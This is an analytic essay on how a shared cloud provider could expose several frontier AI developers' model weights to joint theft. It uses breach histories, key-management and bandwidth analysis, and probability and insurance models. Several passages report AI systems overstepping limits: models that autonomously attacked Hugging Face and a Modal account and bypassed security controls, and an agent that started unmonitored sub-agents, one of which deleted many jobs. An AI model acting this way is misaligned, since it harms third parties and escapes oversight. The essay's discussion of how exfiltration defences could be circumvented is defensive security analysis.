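Many customers of one provider can also lose data when the provider's own systems work as designed. In 2019 a former Amazon engineer, Paige Thompson, copied data about roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from storage that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. She had written a program to search for AWS accounts with a particular configuration mistake, and prosecutors said she took data from more than 30 organisations. Capital One learned of the theft about four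 months later from an outsider's tip.

The 2024 thefts from customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyses other companies' data, followed a similar pattern. Thieves logged in with passwords that malware had collected from the computers of customers' staff and contractors, in some cases years earlier. The accounts did not require a second proof of identity. The security company Mandiant, which investigated, told roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected and found no sign that anyone had broken into Snowflake's own systems.

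These cases only partly support the second premise. The shared provider played some part in them. Thompson's program worked on one victim after another because they all used the same AWS feature, and AWS later introduced a version that was harder to abuse. Snowflake let customers decide whether to require a second proof of identity. But each victim could have protected itself, which no tenant could do against the Entra ID flaw. Two frontier developers with large security teams could still make the same elementary mistake, but that seems less likely than it was among 165 ordinary companies.

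Stolen credentials are still a common way into cloud accounts. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes findings by Google and Mandiant about criminals who enter companies' cloud accounts and run AI models at the victims' expense. One attacker made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Underground services resell this access, one for about $60 a month. These criminals use the models but don't take the weights. While stolen access is this cheap, ordinary criminals have little reason to attempt the harder theft of weights. States have more reason to, since they may want a model that nobody can switch off or monitor.

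### Flaws that several providers share

A flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to log their activity, later affected several clouds at once, as Heartbleed had. It let outsiders run their own commands on a vulnerable machine. The flaw had been in the code since 2013. A security engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported it to the project in November 2021, and it became public in December. Within hours, attackers were exploiting it widely, and AWS, Microsoft and Google all had to search their services for it and repair them.

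In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a flaw (CVE-2025-23266) in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets isolated programs on one machine use its AI chips. Many cloud providers used the toolkit in their AI services. Wiz warned that a malicious customer could break out of the isolation and steal other customers' data and models from the same hardware. There seems to be no public report of anyone doing so. The flaw exposed only customers who shared a machine. A frontier developer that rents thousands of chips for training probably has those machines to itself, so the danger would be greater for models that run on shared equipment.

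An intruder using either flaw would have to break into each provider separately, and one provider might patch its systems first. But someone who discovered such a flaw and kept it secret could use it against several developers in the same week, even if each developer had its own provider.

### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights this way

No public account of these incidents describes the theft of a frontier developer's weights. The leaks that RAND counted by 2024 had other causes. Somebody posted a copy of Meta's model online after Meta sent it to outside researchers, and Mistral blamed its leak on an employee of an early customer.

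The closest case so far is the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced an autonomous attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Hugging Face resembles a shared cloud provider because it holds many developers' models in one place. However, most of those models are already public, and there is no public evidence that the attackers took private weights from a frontier developer.

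The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, since a developer might miss such a theft or prefer not to announce it.

There are too few known cases to estimate precisely how often provider-wide compromises happen. If Storm-0558's was the only one exploited at AWS, Microsoft or Google from 2021 to 2026, the rate was one event in 18 provider-years, or roughly 6% a year for each provider. Assuming such intrusions happen independently and at a constant rate, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 31% a year. Undetected intrusions would raise the estimate. So might borderline cases, such as the one Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, when Russian intelligence got into its corporate e-mail and later some of its source code. These figures cover access to tenants of any kind, so the rate for theft of model weights must be lower.

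### AI systems that find flaws

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful now that AI systems can find many serious flaws. Wiz found the 2025 Cosmos DB flaw with help from an early version of Atlas, its AI vulnerability researcher, but does not say how much of the work Atlas did. Vaisha Bernard of the Dutch firm Eye Security told CNA that researchers had recently been finding many severe flaws at infrastructure providers. Karl Fosaaen of the security firm NetSpi called the Cosmos DB flaw serious but said such discoveries occur periodically across cloud services. Neither gave a count, so it is hard to tell whether the rate has changed.

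According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had also got into a customer's account on Modal, a cloud platform. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *What Also Happened*, OpenAI later said it had notified dozens of third parties. In some of those cases its models may have bypassed security controls, and in others they had caused other problems, such as disrupting a website. The Modal case involved one customer's account, so it is not evidence that AI systems can already break into a provider's core. It does suggest that the number of attempts could grow well beyond what human attackers could manage.

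Defenders can use powerful AI models too. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected companies access to one so that they can find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Cloud providers are well placed to benefit because they can repair a service for all their customers at once. The U.S. Treasury listed quick patching as one advantage of large providers. Microsoft, for example, repaired Entra ID in three days. With Log4j, by contrast, thousands of organisations each had to find and fix their own copies.

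However, providers may not be able to keep up with repairs if AI tools find many design faults as large as the platform-wide Cosmos DB key, which Microsoft took about eight months to eliminate. An attacker needs only one fault that the provider has missed. Better code would also not have prevented everything that went wrong in 2023, when Microsoft left an old key in use and somehow lost control of it.

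The older cases are still good evidence of how much access a single key or faulty check can give, since providers still run shared identity and management systems. They are much weaker evidence of how often attackers will gain that much access. A rise in published flaws would not make this clear, because it could mean that defenders are finding and fixing old flaws or that new ones are appearing faster. Outsiders could judge better if providers published every cross-tenant flaw they found, including those fixed internally, with the date each was introduced.

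## What would let one breach yield several developers' weights

An intruder who gets into a cloud provider's own systems has not yet stolen a model. The argument's third premise is that such an intrusion would yield weights, and for each developer that takes four things. The intruder must:

1. reach the developer's stored files or the machines running its models;
2. get the weights in readable form;
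3. find a way to move terabytes of data out;
4. finish before anyone notices and cuts off access.

A developer keeps its weights if any one of these fails. Whether several developers lose theirs together depends largely on who controls the barriers.

| What the intruder needs | Barriers the developer controls | Barriers the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Access to files or running machines | Number of copies; permissions on its own accounts | Identity service; virtualization; accounts for resold models |
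| Readable weights | Keys held outside the provider | The provider's key service; isolation built into its machines |
| A way to move terabytes | Outbound limits on equipment the developer runs | The cloud's network and storage rules |
| Enough time | The developer's own alarms | The provider's logs and alarms |

When one developer's own barrier fails, its rivals' barriers may still hold. A provider's barrier can fail for every tenant together.

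Suppose an intruder has a 50% chance (an invented figure) of meeting each of the four conditions once the earlier ones are met. The chance of stealing one developer's weights is then 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If all four conditions depend on the provider's barriers, whatever works against one developer works against the next, so the chance of stealing two developers' weights is also about 6%. If all four depend on each developer's own barriers, and those barriers fail independently, the chance of stealing both is about 0.4%. If two depend on the provider's barriers and two on each developer's own, it is about 1.6%.

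### Reaching the files or the machines

Many of the defences developers describe are meant to stop attackers who get in through the developers' own staff. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists ten controls that protect its weights, four of which make it harder to misuse an employee's account or computer: a second employee must approve access to the weights, staff log in with physical security keys, only approved devices can connect, and those devices run only approved software. An attacker who starts inside the cloud provider's management systems may never need a developer employee's account or computer.

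Other controls limit what a thief can do with a stolen cloud credential. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved networks. Anthropic also blocks anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter, using what it calls "cloud-native policy enforcement", meaning that Anthropic writes the rule and the provider's software applies it. An intruder who controlled that software might bypass every tenant's rules, however carefully written.

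A developer controls even less when the provider resells its model. Amazon's catalogue of AI models, Bedrock, includes models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to AWS's *Data protection*, each developer has a separate deployment account in each region, but the Bedrock team owns and runs all the accounts, and the developers cannot access them. Keeping the accounts separate protects less against an intruder with the Bedrock team's access than against a mistake in one account.

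AWS tries to limit those powers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" model for data security, which presumably means that staff cannot ordinarily read what the machines are processing. If this protects weights as well as customers' data, an intruder would need more than a staff member's login. But both developers would still rely on AWS's protection, and a flaw in it could expose them both.

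The U.S. Treasury warned that an incident in identity and access management can affect multiple regions, so keeping the weights in only one region would not help much.

### Who can unlock a stored copy

Developers can encrypt stored weights under three broad arrangements, which differ in who can have the file decrypted.

| Arrangement | Who can have the file decrypted | If an intruder controls the provider's key service |
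|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed keys | The provider's services | Probably readable, for every tenant that uses this arrangement |
| Customer-managed keys inside the provider's service | Whoever the customer permits, with the provider's service checking | Possibly readable, though the customer may see the requests in its logs |
| Customer-held keys | The customer's own system, outside the provider | Unreadable unless the customer's system releases the key |

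Customer-managed keys sound stronger than they are. When a customer uses one to encrypt a customised model in Bedrock, AWS creates a "grant" that lets Bedrock use the key. Bedrock then sends decryption requests to AWS's key service, as AWS's *Encryption of custom models* explains. The customer can monitor how Bedrock uses the key and can withdraw permission, which is useful against an intruder with limited access. But the file, the permission and the service that checks the permission are all at AWS. (These pages are about customers who adapt existing models. A frontier developer may have negotiated something different for its own weights.)

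When developers hold their own encryption keys, each controls its own protection, so a breach of the provider could expose one developer's weights without exposing another's. But a developer still has to release its key whenever one of the provider's machines loads the model. If the developer's system gives the key to any machine with valid credentials from the provider, an intruder who can forge those credentials may get it too. Customer-held keys therefore work best for models that nobody is running, such as archived versions.

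Some financial institutions told the U.S. Treasury that their cloud contracts needed to address what happens to encryption keys. Even the larger institutions had negotiated custom terms only on a limited basis. Frontier developers spend far more and should be able to get better terms, but little is public about who holds their keys.

### Weights in use

Encrypting stored weights does not protect the copy in a chip's memory, which the chip ordinarily needs unencrypted. A popular model's weights therefore stay decrypted all day on many machines. Someone who controls the underlying software on those machines may be able to read that memory without opening the stored file or requesting a key.

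Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* starts from the claim that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its computing provider. This seems right for a model running on ordinary rented machines, but it is too strong for a stored copy encrypted with a key the provider has never had.

Confidential computing is meant to protect the running copy. The machine starts in a protected mode that shields its memory from the provider's software. The hardware then signs a statement of which software is running, a step called attestation. The developer's key system checks the statement and releases the key only if the developer has approved that software. The machine then decrypts the weights inside the protected memory. Forged credentials from the provider are therefore no longer enough to get the key.

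The developer now has to trust whoever designed the hardware. If NVIDIA designed it, one flaw could expose developers at several cloud providers. If Google or Amazon designed it for its own cloud, that company also runs the data centre, so an intruder with deep access to the company might be able to undermine both the hardware protection and the data centre. The hardware also remains vulnerable to physical tampering.

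It is unclear how much developers already use confidential computing. Anthropic has published a paper on what it would require for running models, and in November 2025 Habryka wrote that most of the measures in the paper were not standard practice in data centres. He inferred from the paper's framing and timing, without inspecting anything, that Anthropic's own providers did not fully comply.

### Moving terabytes out

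A frontier model is a very large file, which helps the defender because large files take longer to transfer. Transfer time is file size divided by connection speed. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

- At 1 gigabit a second, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
- At 10 megabits a second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

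Storing each parameter in two bytes would double these times. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", and a 3 TB model would take almost 28 days at the lower speed.

Limiting outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second helps only if defenders stop an intrusion quickly. The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service lasted at least 40 days, long enough to move more than 4 TB at that rate. To make a 1 TB transfer take 90 days, a developer would have to limit outgoing traffic to about 1 megabit a second across all routes combined. If the limit were instead 10 megabits a second on each route, a thief using ten routes could move 1 TB in less than a day.

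Limits this tight would be hard to apply where a model serves the public, because its answers have to leave the site. A site that generates a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, sends out about 32 megabits of text per second. Storage systems can have much lower limits because they rarely need to send data outside.

In its May 2025 account of its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic called its outbound bandwidth limits "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new controls. It expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had seriously compromised its systems in other ways would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic said its security systems could block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft.

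The February 2026 Risk Report claimed only that the limits make large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable". None of these accounts gives the permitted speed, so outsiders cannot do the calculation above for Claude. A security blog's review of the next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found the same ten controls. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so the outbound limits may have undisclosed exceptions.

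Anthropic also said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. By May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. In October it reported somewhat better progress. It had built prototype environments to test how its work would run under extreme security practices, had begun deploying some of the necessary controls in production, and planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. It had not focused on comparable physical security.

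A limit on outbound traffic protects only the copies of the weights stored behind it. Anthropic requires outside partners that host its models to have equivalent security controls. Its examples include audit logs, insider-threat protections and approval for access but not outbound limits, though the list may be incomplete. A limit on internet traffic also would not stop someone from copying a file to another account in the same cloud, which is presumably one reason for Anthropic's storage rules.

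If the limit is a setting in the provider's network, an intruder who controls that network might raise it. A physical limit like the one in the draft SL5 standard would be much harder to remove remotely.

### One alarm or one blind spot

An advantage of sharing a provider is that it can see activity across all its customers and connect events that would look harmless to each one alone. When it finds an intruder, it can warn every customer and cancel a stolen key for all of them. In 2023 an alert written by one Microsoft customer led to the end of an intrusion for every customer affected. Developers with separate providers would have to warn one another, and might be slow to do so.

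A warning can also help companies that have no provider in common. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own past tests and found three incidents caused by its models, one of which had gone unnoticed for about three months. None involved stolen weights. In a letter, US Representative Casar's office refers to a review of 141,006 test runs and asks whether Anthropic can now confirm that there were no other incidents.

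If a cloud provider's systems do not record an action, none of its tenants will find that action in their logs. AWS does not let developers who sell models through Bedrock see the service's logs. This keeps customers' prompts private, but it also means that developers depend on AWS to notice an intruder in Bedrock.

Developers' own monitoring also has gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an AI agent, working for an Anthropic employee on a cluster with very sensitive resources, started other agents that the company's monitoring did not cover. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because of the deletion, so it might not have noticed if the agent had copied a file instead.

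The same review describes contractors who obtained a key to several of Anthropic's models in April 2026. They could use one, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, but did not reach any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. In the same two weeks, a thief with access to weights could have copied out about 1.5 TB at 10 megabits a second before Anthropic responded.

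### Stealing together or in sequence

An intruder could copy two developers' weights at the same time, or use one lasting foothold in the provider to take them one after the other. Both are joint theft, but they give defenders different opportunities to intervene.

Suppose a thief wants to steal two 1 TB models, each with its own transfer limit of 10 megabits a second. On each day of a transfer, there is a 5% chance that someone notices and ends the whole intrusion. Stealing the models one after the other takes 18.5 days. The thief has a 62% chance of getting the first model and a 39% chance of getting both.

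Stealing both models at the same time takes only 9.3 days. If the provider has the only alarm, and a second transfer does not make it more likely to go off, the thief has a 62% chance of getting both. If each developer has its own independent alarm, and either alarm stops both transfers, the chance falls to 39%, the same as for stealing the models one after the other. However, a thief who steals them one after the other is more likely to get at least one.

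The 5% is made up, but the comparison suggests that developers benefit a good deal from having their own alarms, provided that a warning from one quickly reaches the others. If the thief targets developers one after another, the second might have time to change its keys and close its outside connections before the thief starts stealing its weights.

### How likely a compromise is to yield weights

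Let *s* be the chance that a hosted developer loses its weights, given a provider-wide compromise. It combines the four conditions above and excludes the chance of the compromise itself. *s* alone doesn't determine how often two developers would lose their weights together, because that also depends on how many barriers they share.

*s* will vary between developers and between compromises. It is probably close to zero if intruders can read only email, but it could be substantial if they can issue commands to the provider's identity and key-management services.

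Nobody has published a figure for *s*, and past incidents are little help in estimating it. Since 2021, attackers are known to have exploited only one provider-wide compromise at a hyperscaler. It exposed email, so it hardly tested the defences around weights. Even if it were a fair test, one attempt with no theft of weights would be statistically compatible with any value of *s* up to 95%.

Realistic attack exercises would be more informative, but developers and providers have good reasons to keep the results private. Cloud providers told the U.S. Treasury that they limit physical access and withhold sensitive details to protect their infrastructure. The Treasury also found that large-scale cloud customers were often the most satisfied with what providers told them. Frontier developers may therefore have a better idea of *s* than outsiders.

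There is some reason to think *s* is not tiny. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, no frontier developer can currently stop states that use novel chains of attacks, and Anthropic does not claim that its ASL-3 protections would. A group able to break into the core of a hyperscaler may well be working for a state, so the attackers most likely to compromise a whole provider are among those that developers are least prepared for.

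More copies of the weights, provider-managed keys, and reliance on newer, less secure providers would all raise *s*. Anthropic expects more exposure as it adds computing capacity at providers of varying maturity. Customer-held keys that only attested machines can obtain and outbound traffic limits that the provider's software cannot change would lower *s*.

Anthropic is also moving some work to its own data centres and to bare-metal machines, which it rents without the provider's virtualization software. This removes one barrier that tenants share but gives the developer more to protect. In October 2026, Anthropic added physical and platform security to a set of improvements that it aims to mostly complete by July 2027.

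Until there is better evidence, any calculation should use a wide range of values for *s*, perhaps from 1% to 50%. Mandatory reporting could provide that evidence. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed that policymakers classify the unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". To help estimate *s*, reports of such incidents would have to identify the provider and how the attacker gained access. Providers would also have to report compromises in which nobody took any weights, because leaving those out would make the estimate too high.

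## How hosting arrangements change the odds of joint theft

Let *c* be the chance that someone compromises a given provider in a given year. As before, let *s* be the chance that a developer hosted there then loses its weights. How often several developers lose their weights together depends on *c*, *s*, and where each developer keeps copies. Developers can change where they keep copies even if no provider becomes more secure.

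In the simplest model, every provider has the same *c*, compromises at different providers are independent, and *s* is 1, so a compromise always yields the weights of every developer on the provider. All three assumptions are unrealistic, but they make it easy to see the effect of the hosting arrangement itself.

### Redundancy and exposure

Take a developer that keeps a full working copy of its model at each of *n* providers. To make the comparison simple, suppose each provider also has a chance *c* of a serious outage during the year. The service can stop completely only if every provider has an outage, and the chance of that is *c*ⁿ. The weights stay secret only if every provider escapes compromise, and the chance of that is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. At least one copy is therefore exposed with chance 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ. With *c* at 1%:

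| Providers holding a full copy | Chance that all have an outage | Chance that at least one exposes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

Hosting a model with a second provider as well makes a complete outage a hundred times less likely, because users can still be served if one copy goes down. But it also makes theft almost twice as likely, since a thief can steal the model from either provider.

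The table understates how much a second provider protects against outages, because two outages in the same year stop the service only if they overlap. Two one-day outages on random dates overlap about 0.5% of the time, so the chance of a complete stoppage with two providers is closer to 1 in 2 million than 1 in 10,000. This adjustment doesn't apply to thefts, because a thief who steals a copy in January still has it in December.

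A third provider therefore adds very little protection against outages but raises the risk of theft by about another percentage point. Developers may still want a third or fourth provider because they need more chips. Their reason for making the extra copy does not change the exposure.

### Three developers and three providers

The next table applies the same illustrative figures (*c* = 1%, *s* = 1) to three developers.

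| Arrangement | Each developer's chance of loss | At least one loses | Two or more lose | All three lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one provider | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One provider each | 1% | 2.97% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| Full copies at all three providers | 2.97% | 2.97% | 2.97% | 2.97% |

Each developer faces the same risk of theft in the first two arrangements, so the average number of stolen models is also the same, at 0.03 a year. Sharing a provider only groups the thefts into fewer, larger events, which is worse if one triple theft does more harm than three single ones.

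If each developer keeps a full copy of its weights at every provider, each is about three times as likely to have them stolen as in the other arrangements, and all three developers still lose their weights together.

Developers can have most of this overlap well before they use every provider. If each of the three uses a different pair of providers, any single compromise reaches two developers. Going from one provider each to two therefore raises the chance that two or more developers lose their weights about a hundredfold, from 0.03% to 2.97%.

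There is firm evidence that Anthropic has weights at AWS and Google Cloud, and that OpenAI has weights at Azure, AWS and Oracle. If each provider has a 1% annual chance of a theft that takes the weights it hosts, the chance that both companies lose their weights in a given year is about 1.02%, nearly all of it from a theft at AWS. If OpenAI had no weights at AWS, the chance would be about 0.04%. If the two companies share all three hyperscalers, as they probably do, it is about 3%.

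### When a compromise yields only some of the weights

If *s* is 0.5 and all three developers are back on one provider, each has a 0.5% chance of losing its weights in a given year. If their defences hold or fail independently once the intruder is inside, the chance that all three lose their weights is 1% × 0.5³, or 0.125%. If they all depend on one barrier, such as the provider's key service, they lose their weights together or not at all, and that chance is 0.5%. Real cases probably fall between the two.

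For two developers with independent defences, the chance that both lose their weights is *cs*² on a shared provider and (*cs*)² on separate providers. Sharing a provider therefore makes a double loss 1/*c* times as likely, or 100 times as likely at *c* = 1%, however good the developers' own defences are. Defences that halve *s* still halve each developer's risk and cut the joint risk by three quarters.

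The 1% is only for illustration. The one known case at a hyperscaler suggested a rate of compromise nearer 6% a year, with a very wide margin of error, and *s* could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 50%. With *c* at 6% and independent defences, the yearly chance of joint theft from two developers on one provider is 0.0006% if *s* is 1% and 1.5% if *s* is 50%. Fully shared defences would raise the latter to 3%. The full range, from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 33, is this wide almost entirely because nobody knows *s*.

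Using separate providers also helps less when compromises are common. At *c* = 6% and *s* = 1, three developers with one provider each still have about a 1% chance that two or more lose their weights, compared with 6% if they share a provider.

Developers can also lose weights in ways unrelated to the provider, such as through a bribed employee. If each developer has a yearly chance *h* of such a theft, two developers will both suffer one in the same year by coincidence with chance *h*². This equals the chance of joint theft through a shared provider when *h* = *s*√*c*, which is 5% when *c* is 1% and *s* is 0.5. Joint theft is more likely to happen by coincidence when *h* is above this level, and through the provider when it is below. As developers get better at stopping thefts through their own staff, the shared provider therefore accounts for a larger share of the remaining joint risk.

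### Why banks that diversify can fail together

Economists have studied a related problem in banking. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that diversification can make each bank less likely to fail while making joint failures more likely.

*How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) gives a simple version of the mathematics, in which two banks each own one asset. Each asset's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, and the two values are independent. A bank fails if its holdings are worth less than a threshold, set here at 10% of the maximum. Each bank then has a 10% chance of failing, and there is a 1% chance that both fail.

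Next, each bank swaps half of its asset for half of the other's. A bank now fails only if the average of the two assets is below the threshold, which has a 2% chance. Because the banks hold identical portfolios, they always fail together, so the chance of joint failure is also 2%. Each bank is one-fifth as likely to fail as before, but joint failure is twice as likely. The doubling holds for any threshold up to half the maximum.

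Wagner concludes that if a general crisis does more harm than the same failures would separately, full diversification is no longer desirable, and the best amount may be very small. A regulator might want banks to stay different from one another even though each bank, in its own interest, would rather diversify.

Developers also become more alike through individually sensible choices. Each wants reliable service and more chips, so it signs up with the providers its rivals already use.

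Theft differs from a fall in asset values, however, because a safe copy of a model does not make up for a stolen one, whereas a bank's good investments can make up for its bad ones. Suppose two providers each have an independent 10% chance of compromise. If each developer uses a different provider, each has a 10% chance of loss, and the chance that both lose is 1%. If both developers keep full copies at both providers, each has a 19% chance of loss, and the chance that both lose is also 19%, because compromising either provider exposes both models. The banks became individually safer in return for the extra joint risk, but the developers get no such protection against theft. A developer that cared only about secrecy would therefore avoid the second copy even if no regulator required it to.

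A developer could come closer to the banks' swap by splitting the file so that neither part is usable alone, for example by keeping the encrypted weights with one provider and the key with another. A thief would then have to compromise both providers, but an outage at either would make the file unavailable. This reverses the two formulas, though it works best for archived models, as customer-held keys do.

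Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's calculation but object to his measure of risk. Banks and regulators commonly use value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed only with some small probability. By that measure, diversification can reduce the risk both of a single bank and of the two combined. In the example above, the chance that the banks' combined assets fall short of their combined thresholds is 2% both before and after the swap, because the swap only moves assets between them.

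This objection seems reasonable for banks, but it applies poorly to theft. It relies on adding the two banks together so that one's surplus can cover the other's shortfall, whereas keeping one developer's model secure does not offset the theft of another's. The choice of measure still matters for theft. Counting only the average number of stolen models would show no difference between three developers on one provider and three on separate providers.

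### Weaknesses common to several providers

With separate providers, the chance of losing all three models is one in a million only if compromises are independent. If a tenth of each provider's 1% chance of compromise comes from flaws that expose all three providers at once, such as an unpublished fault in software they all run, the chance that all three developers lose their weights rises a thousandfold, to 0.1%. The chance that at least two lose theirs rises from 0.03% to 0.12%.

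Keeping developers on separate providers would still be much better than putting them all on one, where the chance of losing all three is 1%. But further separation can't reduce the risk below 0.1% while the common flaw remains.

Redundancy against outages has the same weakness. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, recall the 2021 fire at a data centre run by the French provider OVHcloud. Some customers lost their backups too, because they were stored in the building that burned down.

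The same attacker can also target several providers. A group skilled enough to break into one hyperscaler is more likely than most to break into another, as the suspected link between the 2009 Google and 2023 Microsoft intrusions suggests. If one provider is breached, the chance that a second is breached in the same year is presumably higher than *c*.

No one knows how much a shared provider raises the odds of joint theft. Lopez and Nkameni had to assume figures even for outages, which are far easier to observe. In their model, two hypothetical providers have yearly chances of an interruption of 36% and 22%. If the interruptions were independent, the chance of both happening in the same year would be about 8%, but the model uses 16%. Lopez and Nkameni based their assumptions partly on a report by the insurance market Lloyd's, and say they did not estimate the dependence from data.

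### Moving to a weaker provider

Providers also differ in security. Suppose two developers share a strong provider with a 1% yearly chance of compromise, and one of them is considering a weaker provider with a 5% chance. The table again assumes independent compromises and *s* = 1.

| What the developer does | Its own chance of loss | Both developers lose | At least one loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 1% | 1% | 1% |
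| Moves entirely to the weaker provider | 5% | 0.05% | 5.95% |
| Adds the weaker provider and keeps the old copy | 5.95% | 1% | 5.95% |

Moving one developer from the strong provider to the weak one reduces the joint risk to a twentieth but makes that developer five times as exposed. The joint risk falls whenever some compromises of the strong provider would not affect the weak one, which is almost always the case. Even moving to a provider with a 50% yearly chance of compromise would halve the joint risk. A lower joint risk alone is therefore a poor reason to move.

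The move would reduce total expected harm only if the harm from a joint theft exceeded that of two separate thefts by more than about 4.2 times the harm of a single theft. If the weaker provider's chance of theft were 2% instead of 5%, the extra harm would need to be only about as large as the harm of one theft. In either case, the developer that moves would bear the additional risk, while the benefit would go to everyone whom a joint theft would hurt, so a developer has little commercial reason to move unprompted.

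Adding the weaker provider while keeping the strong one gives the worst result in the table, because the developer takes on all the new risk and the joint risk stays the same. This is also the closest match to the public contracts, in which Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly added providers and kept the old ones.

The trade-off disappears if the new provider is at least as secure as the old one, because moving then lowers the risk of joint theft without raising the developer's own risk.

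### Whether shared hosts attract more attacks

So far *c* has not depended on who a provider's customers are. But thieves choose their targets, and a provider hosting several frontier models is presumably more tempting than a provider hosting one.

The appeal of a shared host to a thief depends heavily on how much the thief gains from each model after the first. Suppose, using invented figures, that breaking into a provider costs $30 million and gives a 10% chance of stealing every model there, and that one frontier model is worth $200 million to the attacker. If the provider hosts one model, the expected return is $20 million, which is less than the attack costs. If it hosts three models and each adds $200 million, the expected return is $60 million and the attack is worthwhile. But if the second and third models do much the same things as the first and add only $20 million each, the expected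 return is $24 million, which is again less than the cost.

If attacks did increase in proportion to the number of developers hosted, a provider hosting three might have a *c* of 3% instead of 1%. Sharing a provider would then triple each developer's own risk as well as making the thefts coincide, and the first arrangement in the three-developer table would be about as bad as full copies everywhere.

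Hosting another frontier AI developer probably makes a hyperscaler only slightly more attractive to attackers. Hyperscalers host governments, banks and much of the world's business email, so capable states already have strong reasons to attack them. At a smaller company that mainly rents out AI chips, model weights may be most of what is worth stealing, so a second or third frontier developer could make the company a much more attractive target.

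Hosting more developers can also improve security, because the provider has more money to spend on defence and more demanding customers. Suppose this cut *c* at the shared provider to a third of a percent. Each developer would then face a third of the risk it would face on its own 1% provider. But all three would still lose their weights together about once in 300 years, over three times as often as with separate providers in the common-flaw example.

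Keeping full copies at every provider also looks riskier when attackers can choose which provider to target. If two providers each have a 1% chance of compromise and a third has 5%, a developer with copies at all three has a 6.9% chance of loss, most of it from the weakest host. That figure applies only if attackers don't favor the providers where they are most likely to succeed. A thief who needs only one copy can concentrate on the weakest provider, which would raise the chance of loss further.

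### How insurers model a common cloud failure

Insurers have a similar problem with outages. They can cover thousands of companies against isolated failures because only some will claim in any one year, but a failure at a large cloud provider could bring most of the claims at once.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and lists independence between losses as one of six conditions for insurability. It treats dependence on a few suppliers of AI models as the only genuinely new difficulty, because one supplier's mistake could cause losses for many insurers' clients at once.

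*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a single point of failure, where many companies depend on one supplier, from a correlation, where one outside trigger hits companies that are otherwise independent. It classes the hyperscalers as single points of failure and estimates that AWS, Azure and Google Cloud provide roughly 60% of the cloud capacity that AI agents run on. By this distinction, three developers on one provider have a single point of failure, while three developers whose separate providers run the same faulty software have a correlation.

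In a July 2026 paper, Lopez and Nkameni model outages with an ordinary regime, in which customers suffer mostly isolated interruptions, and a stressed regime, in which one provider fails and all its customers suffer together. They call the stressed regime's assumption, which corresponds to *s* = 1, very conservative. They then look for the best mix of exposure to five providers for an insurer with 5,000 imaginary small and medium-sized companies as clients.

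Several features of the model would need to change before anyone used it to estimate theft risk, most importantly how it treats a customer with several providers. It divides each company's cloud-dependent business among its providers in shares that add up to 100%, so a company that uses two providers equally has half its business exposed to each. But a developer that keeps a full copy of its AI model at each of two providers is 100% exposed to each, which doubles its total exposure.

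Restoring service limits the losses from an outage, but it recovers nothing for a developer whose weights have been stolen. In the insurance model, losses build up during an outage and taper off once service returns. In the numerical example, a backup plan cuts the loss from each further day of outage to between 30% and 50% of its full level. When outages are exponentially distributed, companies whose backup plans started in time lost about €5,300 on average, compared with €6,200 for the rest.

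The insurer's aims also differ from a developer's. In most versions of the calculation, the largest share of exposure goes to the provider most likely to have an interruption, with an 81% chance each year. Premiums rise with expected losses, so an unreliable provider brings in more money. Developers receive no premium for choosing a risky host, although cheaper or faster access to chips may similarly reward that choice.

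The stressed part of the model is a limited guide even to concentration, because it adds up the losses from each provider's failure in turn. If all the providers caused equally severe losses, the sum would be the same whether every client used one provider or the clients were spread evenly among them. The model discourages concentration mainly through its separate penalty for variation in ordinary losses. Anyone adapting it to joint theft would want a measure that rises when several developers lose their weights in the same event.

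There are also far fewer frontier developers than insured companies. The insurance calculation relies on thousands of moderate losses averaging out, and enormous losses at half a dozen developers will not average out in the same way. Lopez and Nkameni do not estimate how often the stressed regime occurs, because they think the probability of such catastrophes cannot be evaluated accurately. Their model can show which providers' failures would hurt an insurer most, but it does not give a value for *c*.

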